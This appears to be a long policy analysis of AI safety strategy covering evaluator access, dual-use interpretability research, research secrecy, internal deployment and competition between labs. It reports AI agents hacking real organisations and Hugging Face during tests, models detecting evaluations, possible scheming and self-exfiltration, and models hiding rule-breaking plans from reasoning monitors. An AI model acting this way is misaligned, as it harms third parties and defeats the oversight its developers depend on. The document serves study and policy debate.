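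If a developer refuses to give AISI early access, the public may never hear about it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in January 2026 Narayan declined to tell Parliament which developers had given early access, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

Strong models can also be dangerous during testing. In a routine AISI hacking test in 2026, agents running Mythos 5 took sustained action against real people and organisations. AISI has since changed its security. An outside body that wants to test the most dangerous models needs protections much like a frontier lab's, which adds to its costs even if it never trains a model.

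### Would rivals let a former competitor in?

Michael Dickens, who has argued that a leading lab should shut down, thinks the case for frontier access is weaker than labs suggest. He argues that much safety research does not need frontier models and that researchers still have plenty to learn from existing ones. For research that does need frontier models, he says, a lab that stopped building its own could make deals with other companies for access to theirs.

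The 2025 findings support the first part of that reply. The second part is plausible for testing, since four large companies have already let METR examine their internal models. Google DeepMind has also agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with AISI for joint research, according to its announcement, reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Labs benefit too, as OpenAI did when AISI found weaknesses in its safeguards.

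But METR and AISI have never competed with these companies. A former frontier lab would employ hundreds of people who know how to train a leading model, and investors might pay them to start again. Rivals would worry about what these people could learn from a model's unedited reasoning or from seeing how it was trained. Rivals also guard against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI strengthened its protections against this for GPT-6.2.

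Safety testers increasingly want the kind of access that labs are most reluctant to give. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that because models can detect tests, outside evaluators now need white-box access, which lets them examine and alter a model's internal workings. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than its predecessor, so this need is probably growing.

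A lab that left the race would therefore probably get enough access to test its rivals' finished models, but much less access for studying how the rivals made them. It could improve its chances of getting access by selling its training chips or signing a binding promise not to build another frontier model. It should also negotiate before it stops, as DeepMind's founders did before selling to Google, because once it had closed it would have little to offer its rivals except its researchers' help.

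### Which work can move out of the labs

The table sorts safety work by what researchers need and whether a body outside the labs could do it.

| Kind of work | What researchers need | Can a separate body do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory and new designs, such as LawZero's | Time, and small models for early tests | Yes |
| Studying how training produces bad behaviour | Open-weight models or a public training service | Yes, though somebody has to check the results on newer models |
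| Testing finished models | Early access, unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards | Yes, if the developer agrees |
| Studying a frontier model's inner workings | The model's weights, or tools that run on the developer's computers | Only with deeper access than labs usually give |
| Watching models at work inside a company | Live internal records | Outsiders can test the monitoring, but the company has to run it |
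| Changing a model's training or withdrawing it | Control of the model | No |

Outsiders can look for faults even in systems that only the company can run, and METR has tried to get past the internal monitoring at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But when AISI found weaknesses in GPT-5's safeguards, OpenAI's engineers had to fix them. If a safety-minded lab moved all its researchers to a separate body, that body would still depend on the lab's former rivals to employ people who understood its findings and had the authority to act on them.

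At present, safety teams have to adapt their methods as models change, so they need to work alongside the people who train the models. Some critics of the labs reply that ordinary engineers could follow good published safety instructions. They probably could if researchers had a finished method that worked on every new model, but researchers don't have one yet.

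## What is gained and lost by keeping safety research secret?

A safety body outside the labs can make the labs' models safer only if the labs learn what it has found. Yet some safety researchers have kept their findings private because they worry that a result that helps people understand or steer a model will also help someone build a stronger one. People in the field call such research dual-use.

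### From a safety finding to a faster model

Interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, is an example of safety research that could also advance capabilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, lists several safety uses, including finding hidden behaviours, steering models away from harmful answers and removing dangerous capabilities. But an engineer who knows how a model does something can also look for a more efficient way to do it.

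In 2022 Anthropic's interpretability researchers described "induction heads", small mechanisms inside a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a text has mentioned Marie Curie once, an induction head helps the model predict "Curie" when "Marie" appears again. The researchers argued that these mechanisms might account for most of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

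A transformer uses attention, which compares every word with every other word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. An alternative, the state space model, reads a text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. This takes less computation for long texts, but state space models were worse at language than transformers.

To find out why, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) gave small models two tests in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In the induction-head test, a model must recall which symbol followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In the associative recall test, it must remember which number went with which letter. Existing state space models did badly, so Fu and colleagues designed a new component, H3, that could remember symbols and compare them across a sequence. They then trained larger models on ordinary web text and measured perplexity, which is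 lower when a model predicts text better.

| Design | Induction-head test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

H3 nearly matched the transformer. A hybrid with two attention layers and H3 in the rest beat the transformer, with a perplexity of 19.6. However, the older Gated State Spaces design scored 19.8 when it also had two attention layers, so most of the hybrid's advantage over older state space models came from attention.

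Gu and Dao (2023) designed *Mamba*, a model that chooses what to keep in its summary of earlier text based on what it is reading. They drew this idea partly from the induction-head test. The 3-billion-parameter version matched transformers twice its size, and the design generated text five times as fast as a transformer.

People worried about H3 before Mamba existed. In *Interpretability externalities case study*, a 2023 online discussion, one participant replied that no advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew larger, but that is now out of date. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of models that keep only a few attention layers and replace the rest with a later version of Mamba. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the largest, with 550 billion parameters, is about as accurate as other leading open models and generates text five times as fast. Nvidia used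 the same hybrid design for a newer model in October 2026, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 2.34 times the output of a similar-sized Qwen model in one test.

A safety finding therefore contributed to more efficient AI, but nobody knows how much. Researchers had used associative recall as a test before Anthropic's paper and might have developed H3 without it. Nvidia's speed also depends on several other techniques.

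Some companies now use interpretability to improve models directly. Goodfire's *Intentional design* (2026) proposes using it to guide what a model learns during training, instead of finding out afterwards. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* describes another risk, which is that if developers detect a model's bad thoughts and train against them, the model may learn to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. Goodfire appears to avoid the crudest version of this by choosing which parts of the training signal to apply, though the critique leaves open whether that solves the problem. The risk gives researchers another reason to keep some detection methods private, since developers cannot train a model against a test they have never seen.

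Safety research could be misused for more than speeding up AI. *Position* (2026) warns that censors could use methods for aligning models, but argues that the research should continue because badly aligned models already harm people.

### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published mathematical work on AI safety for years. In 2017 it began looking for new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments that developers use to train today's models. MIRI announced in its *2018 Update* that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

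MIRI explained its dual-use worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, so the user knows how large the error could be. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing it would not speed up AI. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers relied on it to develop programs that can. MIRI wanted to publish insights like interval arithmetic widely. It was much less sure about insights like probability theory, and thought it would be very hard to tell in advance which kind it had found. It therefore favoured delaying publication, possibly for a very long time.

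The policy was also meant to help MIRI's own researchers think. Some had noticed that they avoided ideas whose consequences they had not yet considered, and reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats. MIRI also believed that explaining half-formed ideas took time and that few outsiders would find them useful. These arguments could hold even if the dual-use worry was mistaken. But the evidence for freer thinking came from the researchers' own reports, and livelier discussion does not necessarily produce better ideas.

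MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting and fundraising would be harder, outsiders would give less feedback, and other researchers would miss insights they could have used. MIRI still expected to make faster progress overall.

Two years later, executive director Nate Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether the team had carried out the idea badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the work.

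MIRI then spent several years looking for another approach. It had decided in 2018 to leave outreach to others, but in January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

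### Did secrecy cause the failure?

We can't tell from MIRI's record what secrecy gained or lost, because nobody ran the same project in the open. The project was unlikely to succeed either way, since a small team was trying to replace the method behind nearly all recent progress in AI. Researchers who published freely had not solved alignment by 2020 either, and MIRI remained pessimistic about most of their proposals too.

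MIRI still managed to hire and raise money, two things that secrecy was expected to make harder. It hired eight researchers in the two years to late 2019, having hoped for about ten. In 2020 it received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, so at least one large charitable funder was willing to support work that the public could not see. A lack of money or recruits therefore probably does not explain the failure.

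Losing outside criticism may have mattered more. A critic might have found a flaw in the theory before MIRI had spent three years on it. But few outsiders shared MIRI's assumptions, so most critics might have had little useful to say.

The benefit of secrecy is just as hard to measure. MIRI published its verdict on the project but not the technical details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the work contained anything that would have sped up AI development. They also cannot learn exactly what MIRI tried, so another team could spend years on the same idea.

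*I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay from October 2023, quotes an unnamed person with inside knowledge of MIRI as saying that "we were overly cautious with infosec" (information security). According to this account, MIRI had feared that Soares's and Yudkowsky's way of thinking would spread through other safety researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. The speaker thought there was too little evidence for this. A commenter on the essay replied that someone who does not know the secrets cannot judge who is right.

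### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London led by Connor Leahy, wrote more detailed rules. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) covers information that could help people build AGI, such as code or a theory that makes training faster. Even the fact that Conjecture was using a published technique could count as hazardous, because disclosing it might draw attention to the technique.

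| Level | Who may know | How to make it more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written list | Every project member and the coordinator must agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as the company or parts of the safety community | Every member must agree, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open, and Conjecture assumed it could not take the information back |

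Leahy was the coordinator and had access to every secret. Anyone could ask to start a secret project, and Leahy needed a good reason to refuse. New work that might conceivably improve capabilities was supposed to start as secret. Staff were to share information about secret and private projects by word of mouth where possible. A deliberate leak meant dismissal, and Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, or a colleague would if Leahy was the suspect.

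Conjecture restricted access to secrets within the company because the risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of people who know. If 30 people each have an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do so is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is about 74 per cent.

The rules also made secrets hard to release, because every member had to agree and each new person who learned a secret could later refuse. Leahy was also running the company, so he could easily become a bottleneck when teams needed permission to talk to each other.

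The policy was still on Conjecture's website in September 2025, but there is no clear public evidence of how well it worked. Conjecture planned to discuss it with staff every quarter. When it published the policy, one reader asked for a progress report after six months, but realised that the report might reveal secrets.

### The cost to everyone else

MIRI's list mostly covered the drawbacks of secrecy for MIRI itself, but secrecy also affects people outside the organisation. For example, other researchers could confirm and help explain emergent misalignment because Betley and colleagues had published their finding. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking safety claims, such as Safe Superintelligence's promise to keep safety ahead of capability.

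Methods also improve when many people use them. In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 debate, one participant compared interpretability tools with PyTorch, free software that many AI researchers use to build models. Thousands of people have reported faults in PyTorch and contributed small improvements. The participant would accept AI capabilities arriving six months earlier in return for tools that let everybody look inside their models.

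Another participant pointed out that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capability, so a useful paper should speed up interpretability proportionally more. But an opponent in the debate argued that safety and capability research are "all one tech tree", just as the same physics underlies nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs. On this view, anyone who understands a model well enough to align it will also know how to improve it. The larger group of capability researchers might even be quicker to use an interpretability finding.

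The history of H3 supports the opponent's view that capability researchers will use safety findings when they can, but it does not show that they benefit more than safety researchers do. Most interpretability papers probably have little effect on either field, and a few may have a large one, so a long run of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next important one will be harmless.

### Has fear held safety research back?

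*I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that safety researchers lose more than they gain by trying not to speed up AI. Almost any work on AI might speed it up, so these researchers avoid promising ideas, publish less and speak less openly to each other. Labs then build their models without the benefit of that research, and careful people give up the reputation and contacts that would make others listen to them. The essay argues that this caution delays AI only slightly, because less cautious researchers carry on.

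The essay also suggests that researchers may be too cautious because they fear making things worse more than they value making things better. As a result, they take a vague danger seriously and dismiss an equally vague benefit. In *Interpretability externalities case study*, an interpretability researcher writes that beginners often worry about the effects of a first paper, though it is very unlikely to have any.

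A commenter on the essay accepted many of these costs but defended withholding particular ideas. Suppose a researcher believes they have an idea that every developer will need to build AGI. If the idea is right, somebody else will eventually publish it. The researcher can keep working on it privately until then, and discuss its safety implications openly afterwards. If the idea is wrong, the world loses little by not hearing it.

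This is a good argument for withholding ideas that would obviously help build stronger models. It works less well for findings like induction heads, whose usefulness to others was hard to foresee. A researcher who withheld everything that could conceivably improve capabilities would withhold most good interpretability research, including work that safety teams need now.

### Between secrecy and publication

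One compromise is to publish safety methods but not capability gains. Anthropic treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and has a formal review for difficult cases. A research team could also test whether a new method raises a model's general abilities, and publish it freely only if the safety scores alone improve. This test would catch techniques that directly make models more capable. It would have missed Anthropic's paper on induction heads, which gave other people an idea without improving any model.

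Withholding capability details can also remove evidence about safety, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's study of its research speed did.

Delaying release gives researchers time to consider how others might use a result. A delay works best when somebody can use the time to reduce a specific danger, for example by fixing a weakness in a model's safeguards before attackers hear of it. With a general insight, perhaps nobody knows what to prepare for. Less than four years passed between Anthropic's paper on induction heads and Nvidia's first Nemotron 3 models. Holding the paper back for six months would have delayed those models by about six months at most, and probably by much less, and safety researchers would have had to wait too. As MIRI acknowledged, a long delay also gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to duplicate the work.

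Researchers can also share findings within a trusted group. Soares has suggested a network of researchers from different organisations who promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities. Members could criticise each other's work and avoid some duplication. But the network would become less secure as it grew, and newcomers would struggle to learn enough to join. Its members might also share too many assumptions to notice each other's mistakes. Anthropic and other frontier labs employ many of the leading interpretability researchers, who would have to keep useful findings from their own employers or stay out of the network.

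## Is a model safer if its developer keeps it for internal use?

A lab can withhold a whole model as well as a research finding. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had built a model that appeared stronger than any it offered to customers. It called the model Model 2 and said it had no plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, agent work and generating data. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it never intends to release, so safety may not have been the reason for withholding Model 2.

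thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too useful to rivals. In a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8 per cent, compared with 50.3 per cent for Mythos 5. On a general index of ability, it was only about a month's progress ahead. Model 2's clearest advantage was therefore in AI research, the use that most worries critics of internal deployment.

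### Which risks withholding reduces

Customers can't misuse a model they can't access. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes how attackers used its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which Anthropic sells to the public, and not Mythos, which had restricted access. This is consistent with the restrictions having worked, but Mythos also had far fewer users who might have misused it.

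Withholding a model also protects the public when a lab's filters fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's document of that name, says Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its protection against chemical and biological weapons. The gap was in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Withholding a model hinders rivals too, because they can't train their own models on its answers.

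These benefits last only while nobody else has a similar model. Open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in AISI's comparison of hacking ability, so withholding a dangerous model may not give others long to prepare.

### Which risks remain

Keeping a model internal doesn't make it behave better. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that labs often give internal models more freedom than released ones. Staff may use a "helpful-only" version, which tries to comply with any request, and may let it read the company's private code or start training runs, which a customer's chatbot can't do.

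Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe. For example, the model could deliberately do poor safety research, hide flaws in code, poison the training data of its successors or copy itself outside the company. In an April assessment, Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but said it sometimes took concerning actions.

A hostile government or a disloyal employee could also steal the weights of a model that no customer has used. Even the existence of such a model is hard to hide. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed it was testing Mythos after an accidental data leak revealed the model.

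Withholding a model doesn't necessarily slow the race either. METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to the company's use of AI in its own research, and a developer can use a model that way without releasing it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

A model can harm other organisations before its developer releases it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI confirmed that models it had not yet released had broken into Hugging Face during a security test (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, 2026).

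In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described what it had paused:

- Immediately after the incident, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then decided job by job what could resume.
- For two weeks, it halted reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models it intended to release.
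- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but continued with smaller training runs and tests.
- It kept many jobs involving its next model, Astra, paused until they met a stricter security standard. Safety and alignment work moved to the new systems first.

OpenAI said it slowed Astra's release because of the break-in and early evidence that the model might have a "critical" level of hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

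In late September OpenAI halted training of its newest models again. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* reports that the company was reviewing other cases, including some in which its models might have bypassed an organisation's security or disrupted an online service. OpenAI planned to add safeguards before it restarted, and thought it might have to pause again.

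Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic didn't think its own most capable models required a pause, as long as it followed the safeguards in its August risk report. Yet Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Anthropic had found that its models, too, had broken into real systems during tests.

### Fewer people to notice a fault

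An internal model has no public users to report its faults, so outsiders mostly learn what the company chooses to disclose. The company's own staff may also miss problems. According to thezvi, models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended internet access on 141,006 occasions and hacked real websites in three incidents.

A follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticised Anthropic's account of its incidents. The earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. In one case, Mythos 5 recognised that its action would be an attack if the setting were real, but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. Customers would not necessarily have caught these faults, because they arose in tests. But Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, so it benefited from a kind of openness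 that internal deployment reduces.

Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" in August. It also said it was less confident than before in assessing Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

### Apollo's warning about closed doors

Apollo Research had described the wider danger more than a year earlier in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025). The paper starts from the point that AI researchers are among the scarcest and most expensive people a lab employs. A model that can do their work helps its developer build a better model, which does still more of the work. The leading lab can then pull further ahead, and it may release less to protect its lead.

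Stix and colleagues describe two ways internal use could go wrong. In the first, the lab unknowingly relies on a scheming model, which secretly pursues its own aims. Such a model could take over part of the company's AI research, including its safety research, and gather resources unnoticed. In the second, rapid progress inside one company gives it enormous power before the government or the public knows what it can do. That power could eventually disrupt democratic institutions, even if the models did everything their owners asked.

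Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that little was publicly known about how labs used their models internally. Later events support part of their argument. Anthropic has built a model for internal use that is unusually good at AI research, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were slow to notice what their models were doing in tests. People inside the labs have also received some benefits first. For example, an Anthropic mathematician used a version of Claude unavailable to customers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

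The prediction that labs would release less has been less accurate so far. Anthropic told investors that it needs frequent releases to remain competitive, and Model 2's general lead was small. Commercial pressure can cut testing short, but it also discourages a lab from withholding its best work for long. A straight-shot lab such as Safe Superintelligence doesn't have this reason to release models, so any it has are internal.

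### The staff debate of November 2026

By November 2026 some staff at the leading labs wanted to stop public releases. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside both companies. They said many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

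One proposal was for companies to keep future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders would benefit from narrower products for business, science and mathematics, without access to a model's full abilities. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether, and some thought researchers could still fix the problem. Employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

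One researcher warned Mills that if models became smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". That is a better argument for stopping training than for keeping models internal, because a model able to deceive its developers could do so even if it were never released. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that researchers warned of risks from internal testing and use.

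An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

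Mills's sources were anonymous, so it is hard to judge how many of their colleagues share their views. Anthropic's answer fits the evidence from Hugging Face and from its own tests, but it also means that Anthropic, which uses Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily, has to meet a higher standard.

### Mythos and Project Glasswing

A lab can also release a model to selected outsiders. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public on 7 April 2026, it gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also received it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic expected other developers' models to reach the same level soon and wanted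 defenders to repair their software first.

Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years before Anthropic reported it and the maintainers fixed it.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software. The free use probably cost the company less than the listed price, and even the full $100 million would have covered only about a day of its compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. Participants who used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Anthropic therefore gained some large customers for a model it was withholding from everyone else, but gave up what it could have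 earned from a general release.

The main objection is that a private company decided who could protect themselves. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access before Anthropic extended it to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). The first recipients included two of Anthropic's largest shareholders, Amazon and Google, as well as the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait.

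The choice can reasonably be defended. The partners' software runs on a large share of the world's computers, so people who never used Mythos benefited from the repairs. Somebody also had to choose quickly. Anthropic suggested that an independent body of companies and governments might eventually take over the work. In October it instead expanded its own programme, with three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. An application process is fairer than making people lobby for access, but Anthropic still decides who gets it. In September it had reportedly left even AISI without Mythos 5.1.

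OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both kinds of restricted release reduce misuse and let some outsiders see what a model can do, but they are a poor substitute for an independent safety test. Glasswing's partners, for example, used Mythos to look for faults in their own software rather than to test Mythos itself.

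### What the law requires

Many laws on AI apply when a company "deploys" a system. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and concluded that the word could cover internal use in most of them. Kwon and Casper looked more closely at four and found gaps in each. The table gives the position in January 2026.

| Law or bill | Does it cover internal use? | What it requires | Main gap |
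|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably, though it exempts systems made and used only for scientific research | A general safety framework and reports of serious incidents; a detailed report on the model only when it goes on the market | The developer decides which changes call for a new assessment |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers | No independent check |
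| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, but only in New York | Similar summaries, registration and incident reports within 72 hours; no protection for whistleblowers | No independent check |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | No enforcement before external release | Code, data and weights if a regulator asks | The regulator has to know which company to ask |

California's and New York's laws impose the strongest requirements on internal use, but they rely on what developers know and report. A reporting deadline doesn't help while the developer is unaware of an incident, as Anthropic was for about three months. Both laws also use the undefined word "extensively" to help determine when duties apply.

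Periodic reports suit products better than internal models. A company usually keeps each version of a model it sells stable for customers, but it can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, so last quarter's summary may describe a system that has since changed. Kwon and Casper contrast periodic reporting with oversight in nuclear power, where US inspectors work on site, and in medicine, where companies must submit trial plans before testing a drug on people.

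### What safe internal use would need

Stix and colleagues want labs to test models for scheming before staff begin to use them. These tests are only as good as the lab's methods, and Anthropic has struggled to make its methods keep pace with its models. In its February risk report, it based a judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. A lab has more need to contain a model if it can't test it well.

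OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for jobs that run code written by a model, so that a single break-in doesn't give access to the internet or other company networks. Labs would also have to restrict which employees can use a powerful model, change its instructions or give it new tools. According to thezvi, Anthropic's August report disclosed a case where nobody was monitoring unrestricted agents that had access to sensitive resources.

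Monitoring has to cover testing and training as well as everyday use. Before the break-in, OpenAI had not monitored every job in which models used tools, and its staff had struggled to keep up with the data from fast, simultaneous tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Its new system inspects a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are supposed to pause the activity.

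This monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the compute needed to run the models it covers. A rival that skipped it could use those chips for research, so a lab that monitors carefully when others don't puts itself at a disadvantage. The monitoring might still miss something. Reuters reports that early research shows a model may leave its plans to break rules out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI's officials acknowledged open questions about how well monitoring that reasoning works.

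Stix and colleagues therefore also recommend an internal team to enforce the rules, a board to supervise decisions about internal use, and emergency plans agreed with governments. Under their proposal, labs would tell selected officials about a model's abilities and safeguards before using it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of the company's risk reports, but had not done so for the August report. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but it would also need the power to stop internal use, since the models that broke into Hugging Face did so before their release.

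## What influence does a lab gain by staying in the competition?

A lab can control its own models well without making its rivals' models any safer. People who favour engagement expect a competing lab to influence others too, with rivals copying its good practices and governments listening to its advice. They also think safety-minded employees can get precautions adopted at companies that would otherwise skip them.

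### The race to the top

Anthropic's leaders hope that its example will start a "race to the top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that this means getting companies to compete on safety, not hurrying to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind. Other labs can use the safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and its risk reports help the public judge the industry. If a responsible practice also attracts staff and customers, rivals have a selfish reason to match it.

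Amodei's most specific evidence comes from recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since the labs compete hard for the same researchers, but he doesn't name the practices or the companies, so outsiders can't check it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that some candidates may praise a practice mainly to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what researchers want.

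A reputation for safety also draws people into the competition. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of them because of its responsible practices. But in the sample week Anthropic reported, only about 6 per cent of its AI research compute went to safety. Many of the people its reputation attracts are therefore probably helping to make its models more capable.

Amodei acknowledges that a leading lab has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. He adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a lab that isn't in the lead. In thezvi's view, this weakens the case for racing to be first. He also thinks Anthropic's best practices are still far from adequate, so he doesn't think the benefit of rivals copying its safety work makes up for the harm of their copying its speed.

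### A safety policy that spread

The best-documented test of Anthropic's influence is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted its approach to managing risk to be "exportable". The policy's first version, from September 2023, defined levels of dangerous ability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

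Anthropic was the first company to publish such a framework, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. GovAI also says these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

The order of events is consistent with the race to the top, but companies had other reasons to write such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, 16 AI companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks. A promise to pause also has little effect on a company until one of its models comes close to the danger level.

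The policy's influence on the law may last longer, because a company can't repeal a statute the way it can drop an inconvenient promise. But the law doesn't necessarily hold a lab to the best standard the lab has set for itself. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance document for SB 53 that is separate from its main policy.

### The 2026 revision

Anthropic had already loosened parts of its policy before 2026. In October 2024 it raised one limit on the time between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent testing had left teams too little time to improve their methods. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of disloyal employees its security had to stop. It gave technical reasons for both changes, and the 2024 version kept the promise not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards.

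In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its pledge to pause, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the old policy had applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

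An appendix describes when Anthropic would still delay. It calls models "highly capable" if they could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if they come with a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration in progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | To make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
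| There is strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' safeguards | Yes, until it has done so |
| A rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |
| A close rival goes ahead without strong safeguards | None specific to this case | No, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

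The promises to delay will probably seldom apply. Amodei has written that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a sceptical article about Anthropic. The company will therefore rarely have clear evidence that nobody else is close. Its promise to match careful rivals also no longer binds it if even one rival is careless.

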